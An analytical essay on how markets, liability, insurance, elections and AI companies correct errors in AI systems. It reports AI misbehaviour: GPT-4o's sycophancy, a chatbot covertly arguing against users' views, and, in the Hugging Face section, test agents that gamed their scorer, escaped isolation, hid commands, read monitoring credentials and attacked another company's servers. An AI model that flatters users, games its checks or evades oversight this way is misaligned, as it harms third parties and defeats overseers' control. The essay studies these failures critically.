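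Markets do much worse when harm is slow, hard to see or spread among many people. Nielsen's example is the refrigerator. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). That solved the problem customers could see, but CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which scientists took decades to discover. Governments then had to agree on a treaty to phase out CFCs. The largest producer, Du Pont, supported the change, partly because it had spent years developing substitutes it could sell.

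The feedback fails partly because the harm falls on outsiders. If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the victims are patients who neither bought nor sold the model. Goldstein and Salib describe such harms as failures of bargaining, because people who could negotiate easily might pay a company to be more careful or demand payment for the risk. AI may make negotiation easier, but it won't help people who don't know they are in danger, and nobody can identify the future victims of a cyberattack in time to negotiate for them.

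Buyers may also be unable to judge quality, even after using a product. A patient who recovers doesn't know whether the treatment helped, and someone who follows an AI system's legal advice may never learn that it was bad. Sellers then have little reason to pay for quality that customers can't recognise, and careless sellers can undercut careful ones.

The damage may also exceed everything a firm owns. A company can't lose more than it has, so its owners treat any larger loss as if it stopped there. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986) that such a company takes too little care and engages in too much risky activity. The asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and for years the trust set up to compensate its victims has paid only about 5% of the value of their claims.

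Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. The firm can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is at most $100 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm.

Suppose the firm could halve the risk by spending $500 million a year. That would save society $5 billion a year but save the firm at most $50 million, so a firm that cared only about profit would refuse. Its directors might spend the money anyway, because they care about other people or would be in danger themselves, but the market wouldn't reward them for it.

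When disasters are very rare, investors and customers also have almost nothing to learn from. A firm with a 1% yearly risk has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. A firm with a tenth of that risk has a 99% chance. If neither has a disaster, the two look almost identical after ten years, except that the careless one has spent less on safety and may have used the savings to cut prices and win customers.

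### When users approved of the fault

Customer feedback can both cause an error and expose it, as happened with GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

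Part of the cause was how OpenAI had trained it. Developers improve a model using reward signals, which are scores that determine which answers training favours. OpenAI had added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), the company said that each of its recent changes had seemed helpful on its own, but that together they had weakened its main reward signal. People often like being agreed with, so giving their ratings more weight favoured agreement.

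OpenAI had also missed a chance to stop the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, recounts that the company's standard tests didn't detect the fault. A few expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but it did well in trials where some users received the new version and others the old one. The company trusted the clear approval of many customers over the testers' vague warning and released the model.

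Other customers then complained, and on 28 April, three days after the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the update. Few institutions admit and undo a mistake that fast. OpenAI could because users saw the flattery in their own conversations and because the model ran on the company's own servers, where it could restore the old version. Complaints mattered more than cancellations, since three days is too short for lost subscriptions to show up in a company's accounts.

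The complaints came from people who recognised flattery and disliked it. A user whose delusions the model had confirmed would have had much less reason to object. Complaints can also push a company the other way, as when users objected that ChatGPT 5 was less warm and OpenAI restored the warmth. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure, but people can be satisfied for years with something that harms them.

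### The failure of Character.AI

Character.AI runs a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, and it became popular with teenagers. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of talking to the chatbots. His mother sued the company that October, and other families followed. On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, who blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

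Character.ai's bankruptcy filings make it doubtful that the market removed the company because it had harmed its customers. The company said in the filings that legal costs contributed to its failure, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). The chatbots cost too much to run and brought in too little. A more profitable company with the same safety record might have paid the families and carried on.

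The lawsuits may have done more good before the bankruptcy. In November 2025 the company stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. That correction was important, but it came 21 months after the boy's death, and regulators were also pressing for changes.

The bankruptcy won't remove the product. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's own announcement, names a buyer that bid more than $32 million and plans to keep the service running. Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The sales will bring in about $52 million if the court approves them after hearings on 7 and 8 December. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. Anyone with an unpaid claim must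 share what is left with other creditors, and a buyer in this kind of sale usually takes the business free of its old debts.

In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and much of the money went to shareholders. Google was a defendant in several of the lawsuits, and the two companies agreed to settle them in January 2026. But the prospect of bankruptcy is a weak deterrent when founders or investors can take the profits before the claims arrive.

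Public officials also had to protect people the sale might have harmed. State attorneys general told the judge that selling users' data raised concerns about privacy and the protection of minors, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. Under the terms the company has since announced, the buyer won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

### The case that markets already discipline AI companies

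Zhang (2025) argues in *Nirvana AI Governance* that people who want more regulation often compare real companies with an ideal government. The economist Harold Demsetz called this the nirvana approach. A fault in a market doesn't prove that officials would do better, because they may lack technical expertise, learn about problems late and respond slowly. Zhang also argues that companies under enough competitive pressure will keep making their systems safer without being told to, especially when users can see the improvement.

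AI companies have spent heavily on making chatbots more helpful and less offensive, and Nielsen accepts that market incentives are part of the reason. Business customers can demand more than that. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) notes that some AI suppliers have offered to cover customers' legal losses without limit to keep selling. This gives those suppliers a strong reason to prevent those losses.

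Zhang is right that regulators need the same scrutiny as markets. But the argument is strongest for faults that users can see, as they could with GPT-4o, and it offers little reassurance about a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Nielsen argues that companies tend to keep up safety work only as far as it supports growth. Safety work can even increase the danger, because a better-behaved product brings in customers and money for building more powerful models. This may be too pessimistic about what determined managers can do, but they would have to keep spending on safety while competitors spent less.

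### Liability, insurance and disclosure

Liability fills this gap in market feedback by making a company pay outsiders for the harm it does them. In May 2025 the judge in the Florida case allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to go ahead, treating the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design. Because the case was settled, no jury will decide whether that design was defective. The European Union revised its product liability rules in 2024 to cover software, including AI, and medically recognised psychological harm. Victims there don't need to prove negligence by the manufacturer, but they must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

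Liability can't solve the problem of the $10 billion firm, because a court can't collect money that the firm doesn't have. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy: when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the risk the company took. Companies could then learn from near misses, which are more common than disasters. But the firm in the example imposes an expected loss of $10 billion a year, as much as the whole firm is worth. Paying the full cost of its risk would force it to become much safer or close.

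Compulsory insurance could make the firm bear more of the cost. Suppose the law required $100 billion of cover, and the insurer charged only its expected payout of 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion a year. The table compares the firm's incentives with and without the insurance, assuming the insurer cuts the premium if the risk falls.

| | No insurance | $100 billion of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's expected yearly cost | $100 million | $1.1 billion |
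| Firm's yearly saving from halving the risk | $50 million | $550 million |
| Society's yearly saving from halving the risk | $5 billion | $5 billion |

With insurance, the $500 million safeguard becomes worth buying, even though the cover is only a tenth of the possible harm. The law would have to require this much cover, because the firm would never voluntarily pay $1 billion a year mostly to protect other people. The insurer must also be able to tell whether the safeguard works. If it charged every firm the same premium, the firm would again save only $50 million by halving the risk.

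Insurers have sometimes made their customers safer. Tomei and colleagues describe commercial property owners who installed new roofs in response to rising premiums. Roofs fail often enough for insurers to know which ones are safer, but Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that AI is harder to insure, because its workings are opaque and many businesses rely on the same few models.

Shared models are a serious problem for an insurer. If it covers 1,000 businesses that each have an independent 1% chance of a claim in a given year, it should expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 depend on one model with a 1% chance of failing each year, the average is still ten, but the insurer will have no claims in most years and 1,000 in a year when the model fails. Insurers have become cautious, and in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American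 insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

Nuclear power shows how much insurance can cover. American law requires reactor operators to buy private cover and to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, which together provide about $16 billion. Because operators share the losses, each has a reason to care about its competitors' safety. But the Fukushima disaster in Japan cost about ten times as much. Insured losses from all the world's natural disasters in 2024 came to about $140 billion, and no insurance market could absorb a $1 trillion loss without government support.

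A government could instead tax dangerous AI systems according to the harm they are likely to cause, but it would have to estimate that harm. Nielsen notes that official American estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide went from about $50 under President Obama to less than $10 under President Trump and more than $200 under President Biden. The likely harm from an AI model is much harder to price. Nielsen therefore suggests starting with narrower taxes, for example on security vulnerabilities.

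Disclosure is cheaper, and it would give insurers, courts and customers the better information they all need. Tomei and colleagues want AI companies to publish standardised information about risk, which auditors could check and large buyers could demand before signing a contract. They don't claim that market forces alone can protect society, and their formula for the value of an AI investment shows one reason why. The formula subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the expected return but leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone adds it, so an investor could read the disclosures carefully and still fund a project that endangers other people.

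The best-known example of disclosure working has not held up well. Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that this had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader used better data and found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. They traced much of it to the end of a large salmonella outbreak.

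Disclosure is more likely to help when its readers have the expertise to understand a safety report and the power to refuse a deal, as insurers and hospital purchasing departments do. Reports of near misses would be the most useful, because insurers could learn from them before a disaster. But a company that published its near misses while its competitors hid theirs would look the most dangerous in the industry, so few companies will publish them unless the law requires all of them to.

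## Elections and markets when AI replaces human participation

Voters and customers can correct governments and companies partly because governments need taxes, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and buyers. Advanced AI could meet many of these needs without people. Elections and markets might then continue as before but give people much less power to correct governments and companies.

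*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this danger. It describes a catastrophe that could happen simply because many people and organisations each find AI cheaper or better than a person. Most stories of AI catastrophe involve AI systems suddenly seizing power, but this one requires no seizure or plot.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

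The argument starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well but are not guaranteed to. Few would dispute this, since markets have traded in slaves and states have murdered their own citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two pressures that keep institutions useful to people. One is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The other comes from institutions' dependence on people. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of the economy and consumer spending about 70%, so most firms can't avoid serving people. States that want a skilled workforce and a motivated army have reason to educate their citizens and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that dependence matters more than deliberate pressure, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

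The next premise is that AI can replace people in nearly all these roles. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to jobs that required more judgement. AI may take over that judgement too. Competition would speed this up, because a firm that had people approve every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a state that relied on human planners and soldiers would fear falling behind its enemies.

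Once institutions need people less, elections and markets put less pressure on them. Strikers have no leverage over a company that can run without them, and people without wages have little to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits loses less by ignoring its citizens. It might still hold elections, and its ministers might still sign the laws, but AI systems could be drafting those laws and advising the ministers on what they mean.

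A loss of human influence in one part of society would also spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby for laws that let them replace more. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence, and in the worst case could be unable to afford food if AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy.

People might not notice that their share of the economy's output is shrinking, because they could grow richer while it happens. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people buy 70 of them. If the economy grows to 1,000 units and people's share falls to 10%, they buy 100 units, 43% more than before. But the other 900 units go to buyers such as companies that want more computers for their AI systems.

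*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a decade, institutions would have time to adapt.

### Redistribution, oil and votes

Goldstein and Salib reply that if AI displaced workers throughout the economy, most voters, not just a poor minority, would want redistribution to avoid starving. The recipients would still be the main customers, so AI systems would keep producing what people wanted to buy. In the example above, the government could tax and transfer enough to keep people's share of spending at 70%.

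Replacing lost wages with government benefits would preserve demand, but it would make people depend on the government for their income. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden onto the state. Wages come from many employers, whereas one parliament can cut a benefit in one vote. The government would therefore gain leverage over its citizens, who would lose the economic leverage they once had over it.

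Goldstein and Salib also doubt that human work will necessarily lose its value. Suppose a unit of computing can do either research worth $1,000 or ten hours of bookkeeping. Each hour of bookkeeping by AI then costs $100 in lost research, so a firm would save money by hiring a person for less than that. But if computing became so plentiful that another unit produced only $50 worth of research, a person could earn at most $5 an hour for the bookkeeping. Wages could also collapse if AI and people competed for a scarce necessity such as energy. The effect on wages is therefore hard to predict, even if AI does every job better than people.

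The two sides disagree most directly about whether states funded by AI profits would behave like oil states. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens' work. Many of these governments pay little attention to what their citizens want, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states funded by AI profits. Goldstein and Salib reply that this misreads the economist Hazem Beblawi, who developed the theory. In Beblawi's definition, the income comes from abroad and only a few people are involved in producing it. AI profits, they argue, would arise at home, in companies owned by citizens, who could refuse to pay tax or shut down production much as workers can strike.

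Goldstein and Salib are right about Beblawi's definition, but that doesn't settle whether a government could ignore its citizens if its income came from AI. A Gulf monarchy can ignore its citizens because few of them could interrupt its income. If a handful of people owned most of the AI, few citizens could interrupt the income from it either, wherever the customers lived. Goldstein and Salib accept that ownership matters and expect redistribution to spread it more widely.

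Research on oil supports Goldstein and Salib's emphasis on ownership. In "The Big Oil Change" (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross concluded that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took over profits that foreign companies had kept. Goldstein and Salib's other example, Norway, has vast oil wealth and a responsive government, but it is less helpful because it was a democracy long before it found oil and still needs its citizens as teachers, soldiers and taxpayers.

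Finally, they reply that elected leaders need votes whether or not they need workers. Under selectorate theory, a leader who must please a majority has good reason to tax a few rich AI owners and spend the money on everyone else. If one company owned all the AI, a government could win votes by seizing it.

The economist Carvalho argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that elites have tolerated public education and the welfare state partly because they depended on the population for production and military power. Without that dependence, he argues, they would have no incentive to support a basic income. He also describes an extreme scenario, which he considers unlikely, in which AI companies are so closely tied to the security services that they could cripple a country by cutting off its access to their systems. A government would find such a company very hard to seize, and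 he recommends strong competition policy to prevent this situation.

Goldstein and Salib assume that a majority could still enforce its decision against the owners, but Carvalho fears it could not. That depends largely on who would carry out the orders.

### When staff can refuse

Rulers need other people to act for them, and those people sometimes refuse. Soldiers may refuse to fire on civilians, officials may leak documents, and engineers may resign. A leader who expects this may never give the order. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, calls this an implicit guardrail, a limit on power that no constitution spells out. Fisher argues that automation would remove it, because AI systems that do exactly what they are told won't refuse, leak or resign.

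In 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported incoming American missiles, and he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Fisher writes that Petrov refused to launch nuclear weapons, which is inaccurate, because he disobeyed nobody. The episode is still a good argument for keeping people in such jobs, mainly because they may doubt information that an automated system would accept.

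Refusal by soldiers and police has a mixed record of protecting protesters. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, some 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the security forces waiting for them did not attack. In Beijing that spring, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and because too few others joined his brave refusal, the army went on to kill hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

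Automation could matter even if an AI system were as likely to refuse as a person. Suppose an unlawful plan needs 20 officials, each with a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI model do the work instead, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the plan has about a 90% chance of going ahead. This is a common-cause failure. Real officials watch one another and share the same fears, so the chance that all of them obey is higher than 12%, but they still vary more than copies of one model.

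The same uniformity could also make refusal stronger. If developers could reliably train a model to reject unlawful orders, every copy would reject them, even where a frightened lieutenant would have obeyed. People would then need to prevent the government from retraining or replacing the model. Installing different software might take only an afternoon, far less time than changing the minds of a whole army.

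Obedient staff also have advantages. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, note that AI officials might carry out a legislature's wishes more faithfully than people with interests of their own. A newly elected government trying to correct its predecessor's mistakes would welcome that, since officials who oppose a reform can stall it for years. The difficulty is getting AI officials to obey lawful corrections but refuse unlawful orders, especially when the government disputes which orders are lawful.

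Goldstein and Salib suggest two other restraints on rulers who no longer need people. AI agents might have goals of their own and bargain with rulers for a share of the wealth. New technology might also make powerful weapons available to ordinary citizens, giving rulers more reason to fear a revolt. Neither is very comforting, because the first would give leverage to AI systems, whose interests may differ from people's, and the second would make good government depend on the threat of mass violence.

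These objections don't refute the premise that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them, or the claim that AI could weaken that dependence, although nobody knows how far or how soon. The claim that people would then lose influence is weaker, because they could stop working and remain in charge if their country still counted votes honestly and enforced the result. However, a government that wanted to ignore an election would meet less resistance if it didn't need anyone's labour or obedience, and Goldstein and Salib don't fully answer that concern. The claim that the loss of influence would be permanent has the least support, since it also requires some form of lock-in.

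### Too strong a state, or too weak

A government with advanced AI could also fail by being too weak. Bullock and colleagues borrow the idea of a narrow corridor from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A free society needs a state strong enough to enforce the law and provide services, and a population strong enough to restrain it. Acemoglu and Robinson call a state that overpowers society a despotic Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and one that can't keep order or protect rights an absent Leviathan.

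AI could push a country towards despotism by making surveillance and enforcement cheap. Police now review camera footage mainly after someone reports a crime, but an AI system could watch every camera continuously. Many laws are tolerable only because nobody enforces them fully. In 2022 Tesla recalled driving software that let cars roll slowly through some stop signs, as human drivers often do. Bullock and colleagues think enforcing the rule as strictly on human drivers would seem draconian.

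Strict enforcement might expose bad laws and lead to their repeal when they annoy most voters, as fines for rolling through an empty junction would. But a law that burdens only an unpopular minority could survive for decades under perfect enforcement, and that minority would lose the protection of lenient police officers.

More capable systems could also make enforcement fairer. The US tax authority has audited many poor families who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for an old rule-based program to check. Bullock and colleagues expect better AI to handle the complicated returns of the rich and identify innocent discrepancies. But if one system handled every case, a few people at the top could change how the law was applied to millions of people, and no local officials would be in a position to object.

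The state becomes too weak if private groups adopt AI faster than it does. Companies and criminals could use AI to invent convincing false identities or build financial structures that no inspector can follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than any government agency could monitor. Citizens might stop relying on a government that could no longer enforce its rules.

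The corridor is a metaphor, and nobody can measure how close a country is to either side. A country could even fail both ways at once if its government could read every citizen's messages but couldn't find out what an AI company was doing. The idea is most useful as a warning that fixing one failure can cause the other. A government that fights private misuse of AI by monitoring everyone may avoid weakness by becoming despotic. Bullock and colleagues therefore want stronger privacy technology and human oversight of automated decisions alongside more capable government.

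### Whether voters can still judge for themselves

Goldstein and Salib's case relies on voting, which corrects errors only if voters form their own judgement of the government. Until recently it was unclear whether AI could argue more persuasively than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using conversations about ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

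Some of the human persuaders were the best of 1,154 online workers in a persuasion tournament. Others were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the questions and spent about eight hours on paid research. The best performers won up to £1,000. In a second study, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI system and saw what it would have written in their place.

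| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Further points by which AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

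AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that AI won by supplying more arguments and facts, not by using an irresistible trick. If the facts are true, voters who change their minds may be making better judgments. But few people can check claims as quickly as AI can write them.

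Other experiments also found that AI can change political opinions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that AI could make people more confident. If that result is general, AI may be better at raising doubts than at building support.

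Hackenburg and colleagues' participants knew which policy each conversation was about, because they had just rated it. An assistant that people use every day could influence them without their noticing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with a chatbot that covertly argued against users' opinions on a universal basic income when the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved only 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, and the true effect could be close to zero. A single open conversation moved it about ten times as much. The covert effect showed no clear sign of growing over time.

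A tiny average effect could still decide a close election. If opinion on some question were evenly split and followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations would move about 1.4% of people across the middle and turn a tie into a lead of nearly three points. This calculation exaggerates the effect because it assumes that a chatbot could push everyone the same way, including those who already agreed, and that opinions on a policy translate into votes. Campaign advertisements have effects of a similar size, but opponents can see and answer them, which they can't do with chatbot persuasion they don't know about.

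On present evidence, open persuasion by whoever has the best AI is a greater danger than covert influence. Rival parties with equally good systems might cancel each other out, as rival advertisers often do. If only one party had such a system, or the government controlled all of them, the side with more computing power would make the more persuasive case. Voters might then re-elect a government they would otherwise have voted out for its failures.

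### AI assistants for citizens

Citizens could also use AI to watch the government. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests and keep up with events that move too fast for a person. An assistant could read every planning notice, budget and court ruling that affects its user, explain each one and draft objections. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents had to organise a petition to overturn their council's rezoning of land for data centres. With such an assistant, they might have learned of the plan in time to oppose it before the council voted.

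Fisher wants legislatures and courts to have their own AI, because an executive with advanced AI could otherwise act much faster than anyone could check. Fisher notes that if AI made society change ten times as fast, a president's four-year term would be equivalent to 40 years in power at today's pace.

Some researchers would go further and let an assistant vote. Bullock and colleagues describe a proposal for "digital twins", models that learn individual citizens' preferences and can represent them on questions they have no time to study. Each citizen would control their own twin. Even very accurate twins could skew an election, though. Suppose twins vote as their owners would 99% of the time. If the mistakes are random and the electorate is evenly divided, they nearly cancel out. But if all the twins run on one model that leans slightly towards one party, the mistakes could all favour that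 party, and 1% of votes switching sides would change the margin by two percentage points. Bullock and colleagues also ask whether people who delegate their vote give up a meaningful part of citizenship.

An assistant that gives advice and leaves the vote to its owner avoids most of these problems. But it can examine only what the government publishes, and it can't compel anyone to answer. Bullock and colleagues mention a tax department that used a machine-learning model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department was slow and inconsistent in acting on the findings. A citizen's assistant will struggle to get action from a department that has trouble acting on its own model's findings.

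Assistants also need to be independent of the institutions they monitor. A person who asks a company's chatbot whether that company is behaving safely is relying on a source the company controls. Governments could also pressure the companies that supply assistants, since officials have little reason to like a tool that helps millions of people question them. Citizens would be safer if they could choose among several assistants from unconnected suppliers and move their records from one to another.

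### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly in November 2026 about whether people should ever let superintelligent AI make decisions for society. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over such power, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favour of keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

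Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished an AI system that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its report. Anthropic said that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

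Amodei's distinction is sensible, but it may become hard to maintain as governments delegate more tasks. Drafting a law, assessing a benefit claim and choosing which tax returns to audit are all tasks, and a government that delegates enough of them has handed over much of governing without deciding to. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to produce this result. A more useful test is whether people could take a task back without too much expense or disruption. Passengers can stop a self-driving car and call a taxi, but a ministry that has dismissed its caseworkers may be unable to resume their work for years.

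Some people favour a deliberate handover. Goldstein and Salib consider a proposal to have a superintelligent AI system work out what a good society would be, compressing millions of years of human thought into an hour. They ask what should happen if most people reject its conclusions. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal, so they prefer to let the system argue its case in public, with no special power to impose it. They suspect this would change little because the system might struggle to convince people. Hackenburg and colleagues' results make that difficulty less likely. An AI system that can out-argue world champions might win the public debate whether or not it is right, so people would still need a way to reverse the decision later.

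## How AI companies and their regulators correct errors today

The company that built an advanced AI system now holds most of the power to reverse decisions about it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, usually find the faults, hear the complaints, decide what to do and make the changes themselves. OpenAI did all this within days when its chatbot began flattering people. It faced a harder case in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing broke into another company's servers.

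### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it meant to keep each agent (a copy of a model working through a task alone) cut off from the internet and from the other agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

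OpenAI had several warnings, according to its own technical report (cited in Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). Around the end of May, an internal team saw an agent using such a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using a message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) adds that an outage on the message board triggered a security incident on 5 July.

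The attack began on 11 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, doing much of this within 13 hours (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*). Hugging Face went to the police before it learned whose agents they were (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI took about a week to work out what had happened, and it told the public on 21 July.

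Detection had therefore worked at least twice before the attack, and in June the report reached people who could have stopped the test but wrongly decided not to. Nothing suggests that anyone powerful was protecting the error, so the breach doesn't show whether OpenAI's error correction could overcome resistance. If any escape had automatically halted a test until someone outside the team had examined it, this test would have stopped two weeks before the attack. Such a rule would also cause many needless halts, because agents do suspicious things constantly when they practise hacking, but those halts would do far less harm than a break-in.

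Detection may get harder. Wijk and his co-authors found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of the commands it ran, though always on a small scale. Other agents got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. If an AI system can alter its logs and reach the tool that monitors it, both safeguards can fail at the same time.

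Once OpenAI understood the breach, it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In a summary that the blogger Zvi quotes, Heath put the pause at two weeks for the next model, Astra, and said a larger training run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited, as a second reason for caution, early evidence that Astra might cross the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

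The company also admitted more than it had to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the things it needed to understand, and its technical report found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page of monthly entries, OpenAI explains that it first treated the breach mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This correction is valuable because better security alone would have left the cause in place. But OpenAI adopted all these measures voluntarily and can drop them.

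### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to investigate: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They sent three people, who spent six days at the company. The team had about 1,300 very long transcripts, and reading them all on site would have meant more than 70 per person per day. The team used AI for much of the reading, including OpenAI's model Sol, which Jackson and Ford note had taken part in the attack.

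OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. The company could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They praise OpenAI for its openness, and the company twice invited them back and gave them more data when they asked. Greenblatt said their understanding of the agents' aims changed greatly once they had the fuller data, which they received only on the last visit.

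In a footnote, the investigators admit that their drafting and editing were affected by worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it doesn't solve the problem that an investigator who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be gentle. Cotra, one of the three, said afterwards that nobody should have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily.

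### Frameworks, boards and trusts

Most frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities, describe how the company will test for them, and list the safeguards each capability requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies commonly include conditions for halting development, some form of internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updates. Outsiders can compare a company's actions with the commitments in its framework.

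Deciding is the weaker step. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. The executives who want to release a product therefore have the first say on whether it is safe enough.

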